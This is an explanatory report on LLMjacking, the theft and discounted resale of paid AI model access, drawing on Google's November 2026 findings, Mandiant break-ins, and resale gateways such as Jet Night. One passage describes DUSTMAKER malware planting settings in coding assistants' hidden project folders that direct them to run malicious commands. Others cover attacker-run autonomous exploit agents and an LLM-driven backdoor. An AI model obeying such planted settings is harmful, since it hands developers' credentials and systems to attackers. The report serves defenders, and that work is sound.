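# Theft and Cheap Resale of AI Model Access: Google's November 2026 Findings and Their Link to Automated Cyberattacks

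## Paid access to AI models, and what Google reported about its theft

LLMjacking means using someone else's paid access to an AI model, or their AI computing power, without permission, so that the victim gets the bill. "LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, coding assistants and agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. Some thieves use the access themselves, and others resell it at a discount.

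Google published two reports relevant to LLMjacking in November 2026. The first, published on 2 November, is about LLMjacking itself. It comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, and Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for clients. The second, published by GTIG on 16 November, is mainly about automated attacks, including a system that found software flaws and broke into websites without a person directing it. Together, the reports suggest that thieves supply the model access used in automated attacks, but showing that they do would require separate evidence.

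### How providers sell access

The simplest product is a flat subscription, in which a person pays a fixed monthly fee to use a chatbot or coding assistant up to a limit. Someone who steals the login can use what is left of the allowance, and the owner's bill usually stays the same.

Companies that build models into their own software buy access through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The provider meters the text in tokens, units of a few characters each, and charges one price for tokens the model reads and a higher one for tokens it writes:

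cost of a request = (tokens read × price per token read) + (tokens written × price per token written)

At illustrative prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a request in which the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs 55 cents. Requests of that length are normal for agents, which resend much of their earlier work at every step. Two such requests a second for 24 hours would cost about $95,000. Providers limit how fast an account may send requests, and a low limit would stop such a run early, but a company with a busy product needs a high one.

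Many companies rent models through a cloud account they already have, for example with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and pay for them on the same bill as storage and servers. A thief may not need a key made for AI, because a credential with broad rights over the account can be enough to switch the model services on. A company that has never used AI can therefore receive a large bill for it. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes a case from Google's 2 November report in which an intruder signed victims' accounts up to pay-as-you-go agreements, picked premium models and sent requests in bulk.

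Companies can also rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, by the hour. The renter installs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without an account with the developer. The renter pays by time, not by tokens, and no model developer sees the requests. That privacy is also useful to attackers. According to Techzine, GTIG found a China-linked group running open-weight models on compromised infrastructure to avoid the monitoring on commercial APIs.

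In all these arrangements, an access credential (any secret that opens an account, such as an API key, a cloud service key or a live login session) works for whoever holds it. A thief with a stolen API key can send a request and get the answer in seconds, whereas one with a stolen payment card has to buy something, receive it and often resell it. The provider charges the victim's account for each request. Multi-factor authentication, the extra code or device check at login, gives little protection because programs using an API key skip that check and a live session has already passed it. Unless an alert goes off, the owner may first learn of the spending from the invoice.

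### LLMjacking, cryptojacking and the theft of models

The cloud security company Sysdig introduced the name "LLMjacking" in May 2024. Its researchers had found intruders using stolen cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models, along with a script that could check credentials against ten AI services. They projected that an undetected attack of this type could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. They also found evidence of a reverse proxy, a server that relays other people's requests, and inferred that the motive was money. Sysdig's follow-up that September, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), defined the practice as "the illicit use of an LLM through compromised credentials" and listed motives ranging from free personal use to selling access to people banned by a provider or living in sanctioned countries.

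Google defines LLMjacking more broadly, as "the monetization and resource-hijacking of foundation models", according to TechRadar. Thieves do this by relaying requests, running automated streams of them or starting up GPUs. The definition could include victims who lost no credential but left a model server open to the internet. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that attackers built to take over such exposed models. Google distinguishes LLMjacking from lesser abuse, such as getting a shop's customer support chatbot to write code.

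The name LLMjacking imitates cryptojacking, the secret mining of cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Both make money from someone else's computing, and the operators of the agent that Markovic describes used it for both. In a passage quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), GTIG and Mandiant contrast the gradual drain of cryptojacking with LLMjacking charges that spike "in a matter of hours", in some cases past $100,000 in a day. The Google passages that TechRadar quotes don't support its own version, "six digits in six minutes". Mining software on a hijacked computer can use only that computer's processor, while requests to a model API use the provider's data centres, up to the account's limit.

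Unlike mined coins, which are already money, stolen model access is valuable only to someone who has work for a model, so a thief without such work has to find customers. This is probably much of the reason shops and gateways have grown up around LLMjacking.

LLMjacking leaves the model where it is, whereas model extraction, or distillation, is an attempt to copy it by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Google calls this a method of intellectual property theft, and Techzine reports that campaigns against Google's models have sometimes exceeded 100 million prompts. Extraction harms the developer even if the person asking the questions pays for every token. Stealing a model's files is a different crime from both, because the thief gets the trained model itself and can run it without an account. GTIG has also reported thefts of organisations'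 own models.

One reseller can serve several of these purposes. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, has an entry called *AI Service Proxies* on commercial services that resell model access. It lists them as infrastructure for large extraction campaigns because they spread requests over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes misuse hard to spot. It also lists generating phishing messages and malicious commands for cyberattacks among their uses. The entry describes only what adversaries "may" do, so it shows that specialists consider resold access a plausible input to attacks but doesn't document an attack that used it.

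### Google's reports, November 2025 to November 2026

GTIG publishes its findings on the misuse of AI in a series called the AI Threat Tracker, which now appears about once a quarter. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), dated 5 November 2025, reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to save labour and were also deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The edition of 12 February 2026 also reported a rise in model extraction.

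The 11 May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) discusses the supply of model access, though its main finding was about criminals planning a large operation that exploited a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The flaw let them bypass two-factor authentication in an administration tool. Google found evidence that they had used a large language model, and disrupted the plan before it did damage, Fortune (2026) reported. According to El.kz's *Google detects first AI-developed zero-day exploit tied to mass cyberattack*, the same edition described attackers using automated sign-ups, proxy services and tools that combine many APIs to build systems for anonymous, large-scale access to premium models. Automated sign-ups need no stolen corporate account, so cheap or anonymous access does not always come from a break-in.

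Theft is much more prominent in the edition of 8 September, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to SecurityBrief, the tracker reports that underground demand for credentials to Gemini, Claude and several coding tools had risen sharply, with average prices more than doubling during the year. Some password-stealing malware had also begun to collect the settings files of coding assistants, which can contain API keys in plain text. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarises one case in which an attacker used a leaked code-repository credential to start AI services and powerful computers inside a victim's cloud, then tried to get more GPUs. CyberInsider notes that Google's analysts cautioned in September that what they had seen did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking.

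The November reports followed within ten weeks. On 30 October GTIG and Mandiant had issued defensive guidance on agent-based attack tools, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). Three days later, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) described in detail how thieves obtain model access, run up charges and resell the access. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November and subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, focuses on an automated attack system that Google named exploit_agent. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the tracker, explained in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that AI had assisted an attacker in May, but this was the first case GTIG had identified in which an attacker used models to automate the whole sequence, from finding the flaw through writing the exploit to getting in.

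### The 16 November tracker on stolen access

Most coverage of the tracker left out theft. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, wrote about exploit_agent and related tools but did not mention stolen or resold access. The exception is Newsweek, where Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, wrote that Google had identified "criminals stealing access to paid AI services and selling it to other users". Matthews added that attackers sometimes got into companies' cloud accounts and ran AI systems on their computing resources, and that the charges passed $100,000 in a day for some victims and reached $1 million in the worst cases.

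These are Matthews's words, not Google's. Both sums also appear in the report of 2 November, so the tracker's account of theft is probably a short restatement of that report. Matthews places the passage after his account of exploit_agent, but he does not say that the operators of exploit_agent, or of any other attack tool, bought or stole their model access.

The rest of what the press has attributed to Google on the subject this November comes from the 2 November report. This includes the definition of LLMjacking, the accounts of individual break-ins, the division of labour between intruders and "LLM Mixers", and the forecast that thieves will increasingly prefer LLMjacking to other kinds of resource theft. "LLM Mixers" is Google's name for illicit gateways that pool stolen access and resell it to subscribers.

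### Google as a source

Google has access to evidence that most outside researchers lack. Mandiant's investigators work inside victims' systems, and GTIG tracks posts and advertisements on underground forums. Google can also observe how attackers use its own model, Gemini, and it disables their accounts when it finds them. It cannot observe requests to competitors' services as closely. Companies tend to call in an incident response firm when something has gone badly wrong, so Mandiant's cases probably lean towards large losses. The sums reported in the press are peaks at "some" organisations, published without the number of victims or a typical loss.

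Google has a commercial interest in this subject both as a security vendor and as a seller of AI models. It published the November findings alongside sales material for its security business. The LLMjacking report's page has a link for hiring Mandiant, and the tracker's companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (Google, 2026), promotes Google AI Threat Defense. Mancini (2026), in The Hill, quotes GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, from the accompanying statement: "we will have to embrace agentic defense". Google also sells metered models through its cloud, so it is one of the companies that bill customers for model use. The advice that TechRadar reports from the 2 November report is all for customers, who are told to watch their model accounts more closely and give each user fewer permissions. Google would be less comfortable discussing how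 far a provider's own default spending limits let a theft grow.

Still, some of the findings Google published do little to help its sales. According to Matthews, it acknowledged that autonomous hacking tools often leave recognisable traces and that some AI-generated exploits failed to work. Evidence of the trade also comes from Sysdig and the identity company Okta, though both sell security products too. Sysdig described the trade more than two years before Google did, and *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), written for Okta, reported on criminals who hijack AI accounts and exploit free trial credits to resell access at a profit.

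## Break-ins investigated by Mandiant: how access is stolen and used up

Mandiant responded to several LLMjacking incidents in 2026, and Google's report of 2 November draws on that work. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) lists victims in financial services, retail, technology and transportation across North America, South America and Asia Pacific, and reports that the incidents involved multiple cloud and model providers. Europe is not listed, but that may only reflect who hired Mandiant.

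Duggan (2026) points out in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* that Google chose which cases to describe and gives no total for incidents, victims or losses. The cases are good evidence that a method works, because someone used it against a real company, and they show how one step of a theft leads to the next, but not how often thieves use each method or what a typical victim loses. Google ranks exposed or stolen cloud credentials first among the ways in, but the ranking covers only the cases it saw.

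### One theft from start to finish

The cases suggest a common course. A developer leaves a credential for the company's cloud account in code that anyone can read. A thief's program finds it and tests it with a tiny request. The thief then enters the account, searches it for more credentials and creates new accounts and keys, so that cancelling the first credential no longer shuts the thief out. Next the thief switches on a model service, or starts servers with GPUs, and uses them or sells access to others. The company finds out when an alert goes off or the invoice arrives, and revokes the credentials.

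Some thefts take less time, because a thief can use an API key for a model service as soon as they have checked it, without exploring the victim's systems.

### How thieves get the credential

The Hacker News reports that attackers most often got in with a general cloud credential: an employee's access key, a key for a service account (an identity that a cloud gives to a program instead of a person), a credential for the code-hosting site GitHub, or a live login session. Companies create most of these for ordinary software work.

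One group collected companies' LLM API keys from public GitHub repositories, where developers store and share code. Keys end up there when developers paste them into a program while testing it and then publish the file by mistake. Removing the file doesn't cancel the key. In May 2026, the makers of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway through which companies send requests to many model providers, accidentally published a file containing a master key to one of their internal tools. They took the file down but never revoked the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). In October an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code and distribute a version that stole users' credentials.

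Other credentials allow too much access because someone set them up badly. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a group that entered a victim's cloud through a misconfigured service account key and then granted itself access to a model API. Google calls the group UNC6993, where "UNC" marks a cluster of activity that Google has not yet tied to a known group. Another intruder had a service account key with broad permissions over a whole cloud project. Service accounts run unattended, so nobody can answer a request for a second login factor, and the key's permissions are the main limit on what a thief can do with it.

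UNC6993 also tricked people into handing over live sessions. It ran a fake portal for joining a group of LLM users, which asked visitors to copy some data from the genuine AI service and paste it in. The data contained the visitor's session credential, which let UNC6993 bypass both the password and multi-factor authentication. The lure was probably aimed at people looking for shared or cheap access to models, who might expect an odd sign-up procedure. Google's published figures don't include how many people UNC6993 tricked this way.

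Multi-factor authentication also did not help in another case, because the intruders used corporate users' cloud credentials to generate new access keys programmatically. In a separate case, an unidentified attacker used a stolen GitHub credential to read a company's private code, then apparently exploited a flaw in a web application running in its cloud. Google calls that flaw "suspected", so investigators may not have established exactly how the attacker got from the code to the cloud.

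Malicious software also steals credentials, though the evidence for this comes from Google's September tracker, and Duggan's list of entry routes in the November report does not include it. Password-stealing programs used to concentrate on what a web browser had saved. Some now collect coding assistants' settings files, which can hold model routing settings as well as API keys, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*. The routing settings would help a thief work out where a key is valid.

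The criminal group UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, used coding assistants more directly. Its credential stealer, DUSTMAKER, put files into the hidden project folders that the assistants read. *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* (Lojo, 2026) reports that DUSTMAKER also planted settings there that direct the assistants to run malicious commands. A developer could therefore lose credentials by opening a contaminated project with an assistant. The group sought credentials and company data in general, to sell or to use for extortion, so its campaigns are evidence of how AI keys can leak but are not by themselves evidence of LLMjacking.

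The November report also covers a flaw in LiteLLM. A company that runs the gateway typically stores its real provider keys there and gives each employee or program a "virtual key" with its own limits. Duggan reports that attackers exploited a weakness in the way LiteLLM reissued virtual keys to turn a limited key into an administrator's. They needed some access first, so the flaw enlarged a theft already under way. The gain could be large, because an administrator may be able to spend from every provider account behind the gateway. Google expects more such attacks. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes its forecast that criminals will exploit weaknesses in "model routing middleware". The October attack on LiteLLM's users was a separate event, as was an earlier one in March, when UNC6780 tampered with the software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says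 attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

Duggan also lists exposed servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machines. Thieves can use these servers without a credential, and the victim pays for computing time and electricity rather than a model provider's bill.

### Testing the credential and widening access

Many of the keys that thieves find no longer work or belong to accounts with little credit. The group that collected keys from GitHub tested each one by asking a model for the shortest possible answer. Such a test costs almost nothing, and David reports that the victim's detection tools missed the whole sweep. A request made with a valid credential is not suspicious in itself, and a handful of very small requests does not cause a sudden rise in requests. Business Standard (2026) lists such a rise as a warning sign, along with an unfamiliar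 region and activity outside working hours.

Thieves can start testing stolen credentials within hours. In the October attack on LiteLLM's users, the malicious version was available for about two hours, and Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, counted about 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Martin's account of the attack doesn't cover any resulting bills. Still, a cloud account also holds data and servers, so an attacker who checks for AI models first presumably has a use for the models or a buyer for access to them.

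An intruder with a general cloud credential usually wants more access than the first account gives. The Hacker News lists tactics from Google's report that are typical of an ordinary cloud break-in. Intruders mapped the services available in different regions, searched copied private code for passwords and keys, and read access logs for credentials to the victim's other clouds. Some could issue temporary credentials for more powerful service accounts, and used them to empty the stores where companies keep their secrets. Along with the credentials they needed for AI, they took database passwords and keys to other companies' services.

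Charges for model use may be the first visible sign of an intruder who has also copied the company's code and passwords, and cancelling the API key would not undo that theft. The term "LLMjacking" covers incidents of very different severity, from the misuse of one leaked key to the loss of control over a whole cloud account.

### Spending it on models

In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never switched on the AI service that produced the bill. The intruders used stolen access keys to enable products such as Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, or Google's Gemini API. David quotes Google as saying that the charges built up in "minutes or hours". The victim's cloud account already had a payment method attached, and a company is unlikely to be watching a service it doesn't use.

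The method is at least two years old. CyberInsider reported in 2024 that Sysdig had first seen thieves use models the victim had already enabled, and later saw them enable models themselves. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on 11 July 2024 alone. Google's investigations inside victims' systems add evidence that the method still worked in 2026, and on more than one company's cloud.

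UNC6993 followed this pattern after its break-in. In the passage TechRadar quotes, Google writes that the group tried to generate more API keys and enable associated services in "victim cloud projects", and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Google doesn't define "quickly", and the "projects" could belong to one company or several, so it's unclear how many companies were billed.

The intruder who signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements and chose premium models dealt with rate limits, which cap how fast an account may send requests, by repeatedly creating service accounts, using them briefly and deleting them. Google calls this "burn and rotate". It helps wherever a limit applies to each account separately. It probably also made the theft harder to stop, since by the time a defender blocked one account, the intruder would have moved to the next.

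Meanwhile the same intruder tracked the victim's costs on the cloud provider's billing page as they accrued. Google doesn't give a reason in the quoted description. A reseller might want to know how much capacity an account had supplied, and any thief might want to judge how soon the owner would notice.

Another intruder used a victim's cloud to host its own services. According to TechRadar, it enabled agents and set up publicly reachable relays, through which it offered several companies' leading models under a single invented name. It also installed a backdoor, a hidden means of controlling a computer, which used an LLM to reason through instructions and then ran commands on the machine. Of the published Mandiant cases, this one comes closest to combining stolen access with an AI-driven attack tool, but TechRadar doesn't report whether the backdoor's model ran on a victim's account.

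### Spending it on graphics processors

A thief can also take the computing power itself and choose what to run on it. The clearest case is the April 2026 intrusion through a leaked GitHub credential, described in the September tracker. The intruder switched on AI services, started servers, and installed software for running agents and connecting to models, then asked for larger quotas of high-performance graphics hardware.

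Cloud providers use quotas to limit how many GPUs each customer can rent at once, partly because the chips are scarce. An ordinary company may have a quota of only a few, or none. Mitchell and Lojo both report that the intruder asked for a higher quota, while SiliconANGLE reports that the intruder started GPU servers at the victim's expense. The accounts are consistent if the intruder used up the existing quota and then tried to raise it. Neither Mitchell nor Lojo says whether the provider agreed, and none of the three accounts includes a figure for the loss.

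The quota limits the victim's bill because GPUs are charged by time. If a server with eight GPUs costs $50 an hour, running it all day costs $1,200, so a thief would need more than 80 such servers to cost the victim $100,000 in a day. Few companies have a quota that large. An intruder who can use only GPUs will therefore usually run up a smaller daily bill than one who can send unlimited requests to a premium model. To exceed the quota, the intruder has to ask the provider for permission, and somebody may notice the request.

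Some attackers consider GPUs worth this trouble because they allow privacy. Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked group, of running open-weight models in victims' clouds. According to SiliconANGLE, Google ties the group to a multi-year campaign against academic, medical and military research institutions. Spies with those targets have reason to keep the victim's bill small, since a large one would attract attention. Such cases are therefore probably underrepresented among incidents discovered through their cost.

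### Why the bill rises faster than in cryptojacking

A cryptojacker can use only the processors of the hijacked machines, so the cost grows steadily while the mining software runs. A miner with cloud credentials can start more servers, but each one counts against a quota. A thief with access to a model API does not need to start servers, and the thief or the thief's customers can send many requests at once.

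One of Google's cases is a theft connected with Jet Night, a reseller that left one company with nearly $1 million in charges. The attacker made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or over 17 per second. If each request had cost 55 cents, like the long agent request in the earlier example, the total would have been at least $275,000.

The way providers charge also lets the total grow. According to Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many providers avoid interrupting customers' work by setting no limit on the tokens an account can consume and billing for use at intervals. Providers' rate limits restrict speed, so a theft that stays below them can continue for days. Unit 42 says thieves who take over a privileged developer account can also remove billing limits and turn off the alerts that would warn the owner.

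Muncaster quotes Google as having observed charges "exceeding $100,000 in a single day" in individual incidents, and "cumulative charges at some organizations reaching $1m before access was revoked". Google doesn't say whether the two figures come from the same victims. A company losing $100,000 a day would reach $1 million in ten days, but it could also reach that total much faster, or over weeks at a lower rate.

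Google's summary of the report puts the cost to victims at "hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills", which may describe the cases it selected better than the $1 million figure does. Unit 42's casework makes the higher figure more credible. In thefts it responded to, attackers used an exposed credential in a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Neither firm names its clients, so they may be describing some of the same thefts, and both sell protection against them.

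These sums are the amounts charged, and victims may pay less because a provider can cancel some or all of a fraudulent bill. Google's published totals include no figure for refunds. Unit 42 found that victims had "very little recourse" to recover the money, and warned that the cost could bankrupt a smaller business.

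## Underground shops and gateways: how stolen access is resold, and at what price

A thief who wants to sell stolen access has to find customers, take payments and keep the service running. Google's investigators have begun to see separate groups handling the break-ins and the sales.

### Thieves and sellers

Google calls this a "division of labor" in its report of 2 November, as quoted by Muncaster. Some criminals specialize in getting into companies' accounts, while others run the LLM Mixers that resell the access. The published evidence from Google's own cases comes from one investigation. According to the passage TechRadar quotes, "two distinct operational clusters" worked together to break into a company's AI infrastructure and make money from it.

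Other researchers have found signs of the same arrangement, which matters because one investigation is weak evidence about a whole market. Unit 42 reports that access brokers, criminals who sell ways into companies, offer corporate developer accounts on dark web marketplaces, so someone running a gateway can buy what they need without breaking into anything. The AI security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against its honeypots, decoy servers that imitate AI systems left open to the internet. It traced the sessions to a coordinated supply chain that found exposed systems, checked that they worked and resold access to them. That campaign, which Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar, targeted open servers, so it doesn't show how stolen credentials are bought and sold.

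Dividing the work between thieves and shops makes commercial sense. The owner of a stolen credential may notice the theft and cancel it at any moment, so the thief does well to sell it quickly. A shop with monthly subscribers needs a steady supply of new credentials. Selling to a shop also lets the thief avoid dealing with hundreds of customers, any of whom might be an investigator.

Some criminals still both steal access and resell it. The intruder who set up public relays inside a victim's cloud, for example, had also broken in.

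### From a single account to a gateway

A login is the simplest thing to sell. Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums, collected hundreds of posts from fraud-oriented online communities for an analysis republished by Fixed Intel. Sellers there offered discounted subscriptions, bundles of several AI tools, and plans that supposedly removed usage limits. Unit 42 also found many such offers on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, a general shopping site, and reproduces one for Gemini 3.1 Pro at ¥32.9, or about $5.

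A buyer of a single stolen account gets one login with one usage allowance. If the owner changes the password or the provider blocks the account, the buyer loses access unless the seller supplies another account. Sellers can promise free replacements when those accounts are stolen too, since the main expense is finding them. The buyer also has to log in to the provider's own service, as the owner would. The provider can see where that login comes from, and the owner may notice a stranger's conversations in the account's history.

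An LLM Mixer instead sells an ongoing service, and the customer never receives a stolen credential. The gateway issues its own key, and the customer sets an ordinary chatbot program or coding assistant to send requests to the gateway's server rather than the AI provider's.

When a request comes in, the gateway checks that the customer has paid. It picks a credential from its pool that works for the model the customer wants, converts the request to the provider's format, and sends it to the provider. The provider charges the credential's owner and returns an answer, which the gateway passes to the customer. To the customer, this looks much like using the model directly.

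The gateway also tracks how much each customer uses. Shops that sell credit, as many of those Unit 42 examined do, need this record. It also helps shops that offer unlimited plans, because the operator can see which customers use the most and how much has been charged to each stolen credential.

Credentials in the pool keep failing as owners cancel them and providers block accounts. The gateway then switches to another credential, and the customer may notice nothing. A company that revokes its stolen key stops its own losses but removes only a small part of the gateway's supply. Customers lose service only when credentials fail faster than the operator can replace them.

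Pooling also hides the customer's identity from the provider, which sees a request from the gateway's server, made with the victim's credential. If the request breaks the provider's rules, the provider can suspend only the victim's account, and the customer can continue through somebody else's. The gateway's records may identify the customer, but Unit 42 found shops that let people buy credit anonymously, so those records may not contain a real name.

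The gateway's operator can read everything that passes through it. Unit 42 warns that operators may search customers' sessions for sensitive data and use it against them later. A programmer who buys cheap access and lets a coding assistant read a company's source code through the gateway is giving the operator that code and any passwords in it. Another gateway could then sell credentials taken from these customers.

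Running a resale service takes little original programming. According to Duggan, Google names new-api, an open-source gateway program, among the software that one attacker used. Unit 42 also names it as one of a few programs behind a large number of resale services. Companies can use it lawfully to share model accounts among staff, so finding it on a server is weak evidence of theft. However, in some of the thefts it investigated, Unit 42 linked very large numbers of malicious requests to domains running the program. Unit 42 calls these services "transfer stations", a term that covers grey-market relays in general, including some that get access from sources other than theft.

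### Jet Night

Google's most detailed example of an LLM Mixer is Jet Night, which advertised unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Duggan reports that Google put the price of a legitimate equivalent at $100 to $250. Jet Night was therefore 40% to 76% cheaper, depending on which plan a customer would otherwise have bought.

Jet Night told its customers about outages on a Telegram channel. A gateway that depends on stolen credentials would be expected to have outages, because it has nothing to sell while it waits for new credentials, but lawful services have outages too. Duggan reports that Google believes Jet Night relies on stolen keys to make a profit.

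Published accounts of the case differ on who sent the 500,000 requests and on whether the victim's charges of nearly $1 million built up in the same eight hours.

Duggan writes that Jet Night itself made the requests. David attributes them to "one threat actor", and Antipov's Russian-language report, *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours", 2026), attributes them to an attacker. These versions are easy to confuse because a gateway sends its customers' requests from its own servers, so a reseller serving hundreds of people could look like one intruder making many requests in the victim's records.

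The number of people who sent the requests affects what the case shows about demand. If someone working with a coding agent causes one request every 30 seconds, just over 17 requests a second is the traffic of about 520 people working at once, which would be fairly ordinary for a mid-sized reseller. If one person sent them all, the requests must have come from a large automated job, and it would be important to know what the job was.

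On the timing, Antipov presents the requests and the charges as parts of one episode, while Sugue reports the charges as "one incident" and the requests as "one case" without connecting them. These accounts don't settle either question.

If the figures do belong together, the victim was charged about $2 a request and about $125,000 an hour. At the illustrative prices used earlier, $2 covers a request in which the model reads 300,000 tokens and writes 20,000. An agent working through a large codebase might send a request that size, but that would be a high average for half a million requests.

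Unit 42's figures imply much cheaper requests. Unit 42 says transfer stations can generate tens of millions of requests and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees a day, or at most about 10 cents a request. At that price, 500,000 requests would have cost $50,000. Jet Night's customers may have preferred more expensive models or longer tasks, but they would have had to spend 20 times as much per request.

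Google's summary of its cases also fits badly with a loss of $125,000 an hour. If one victim had lost nearly $1 million in eight hours, Google would probably have given that as its highest daily figure, not a sum of over $100,000. The eight hours seem more likely to have been the busiest part of a longer theft, or the part for which investigators had the best records. In that case, $2 a request and $125,000 an hour are both too high.

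### How a reseller profits at $60 a month

Jet Night would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions at $60 to bring in what this one victim was charged. It could make money with far fewer, because the victim was paying for the models. A reseller's own costs are servers, payment processing, customer support and any credentials it buys from thieves.

A gateway with 500 subscribers paying $60 a month takes in $30,000 a month. If it spends $10,000 of that on servers and new credentials, it keeps $20,000. As long as the credentials last, its profit is the same whether customers use $50,000 or $1 million worth of model time that month. The amount charged to victims is therefore a poor guide to what the criminals earn, which may be only a small fraction of that amount.

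A reseller that paid the metered price could not offer the same plan. At 55 cents for a long agent request, a $60 subscription covers 109 requests, and a customer whose agent sends one every 30 seconds would use them up in under an hour. Unit 42 likewise argues that nobody can profit by buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount, and that many operators therefore turn to stolen credentials.

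This reasoning holds for metered access, but a reseller can get access in other ways. Someone who pays $200 for a flat subscription and shares it among five customers at $60 each takes in $300. This breaks most providers' terms and works only while the five together stay within the plan's allowance, but nobody has stolen anything from another customer. Free trial credits, which Kirk found criminals exploiting for resale, cost even less. A $60 price is therefore only a reason for suspicion. The bill that Google connected to a victim is better evidence against Jet Night.

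Resellers aren't billed for the stolen access they sell, but heavy use shortens the life of the credentials because it makes the owner or the provider more likely to notice. An operator can spread requests thinly over many accounts to make them last, or use each account as heavily as possible before its owner finds out. An operator who expects a credential to fail within a day or two has good reason to use it heavily, which may partly explain the sudden spikes in victims' bills.

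"Unlimited" access is therefore limited by the capacity of the operator's pool of credentials. If too many subscribers run agents around the clock, the operator has to slow them down, find more credentials or let the service fail. The seller of a single account doesn't have this problem, because the buyer gets a fixed allowance that the provider enforces.

### Large discounts and rising prices

The largest discount reported for illicit access is 97%, which would reduce a $200 subscription to $6. The figure comes from ClawBeat's *LLMjacking can run up your business’ AI bill fast* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article by the technology site ZDNet. The summary cites GTIG's John Hultquist on the growth of LLMjacking, but it doesn't attribute the discount to him or say which product it applied to. Because the discount is given as "up to" 97%, it describes only the best offer found.

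Other offers had much smaller discounts. Jet Night's $60 plan was at most 76% below the legitimate price. David has seen many Reddit threads offering "unlimited premium AI" for around $20 a month and found the price suspicious, but does not claim to know where those sellers got their access.

The discounts were large, but the average marketplace price of AI-related credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to Google's September tracker. Mitchell's summary of the tracker does not include the prices.

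The two findings are compatible because a discount compares the underground price with the official one, whereas Google's figure compares the underground price with what it was earlier. If a stolen account with an official price of $200 sold for $3 in January and $6 in September, its price would have doubled, but the discount would have fallen only from 98.5% to 97%. Underground prices could double several more times and still be far below what a legitimate customer pays.

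The average price would also rise if thieves stole more accounts for expensive coding agents and fewer for basic chatbots, even if no single type of account became more expensive. Google's figure covers credentials, whose prices may move differently from those of gateway subscriptions. An operator who buys credentials from thieves would have had to pay more for them over the year, but could have kept charging subscribers $60 and accepted a smaller profit.

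Sales data from Kasada, a company that sells protection against automated abuse, suggest that prices rose because more people wanted stolen access, not because it became harder to steal. On the criminal marketplaces Kasada monitors, average sales of paid AI accounts rose from six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed "essentially flat".

An increase of that size calls for caution. The starting point of six sales a day is so low that a few large sellers, or one popular type of account, could explain much of the change. With a constant supply, sales could grow 640-fold only if most of the earlier stock was going unsold or sellers were restocking as fast as they sold. Kasada also sells a product to companies worried about such sales. Still, more buyers competing for a similar number of accounts would push prices up, and Google found higher prices.

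Buyers might also pay more because newer and more complex models cost more per token, as Unit 42 notes. A stolen account with access to these models replaces a larger legitimate bill than it would have a year earlier, so it is worth more to anyone who would otherwise have paid.

Higher prices give thieves more reason to find accounts, which is consistent with Google's expectation, quoted by Muncaster, of "a growing illicit resale marketplace". If the new supply catches up with demand, prices could fall again without any improvement in companies' defences, so a fall would be weak evidence that theft was declining.

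### Xanthorox and the reliability of advertisements

Shops like Jet Night attract customers by offering well-known models, while some criminal services claim to have a model of their own. The sellers of Xanthorox, for example, presented it as an independent AI model, but Google's February 2026 tracker reported that it ran on commercial ones.

Customers who chose Xanthorox to avoid the large AI companies were thus still sending their requests to those companies, through an intermediary. If a provider recognised the intermediary's accounts and closed them, every customer would be affected at once. The service would then need new accounts, which makes such services plausible buyers of stolen access. But its operators could have opened accounts under false names, so its use of commercial models does not show that anyone stole the access.

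The security company Rapid7 found the same practice elsewhere in the criminal market. Some services were useful to criminals, but others were "little more than repackaged public models" at inflated prices, and many were short-lived or deceptive. A commercial model can therefore sell below its official price under its own name and above it under a criminal brand. Buyers who pay the higher price probably do so for the promise of privacy or of a model that will not refuse requests.

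Unit 42 warns that gateways advertising a famous model may send customers' requests to inferior models. Customers may not notice, because they see only the answers, and a cheap model can answer an easy question as well as an expensive one. An apparent discount of 97% on a premium model could be a much smaller discount, or none, on the model the customer gets.

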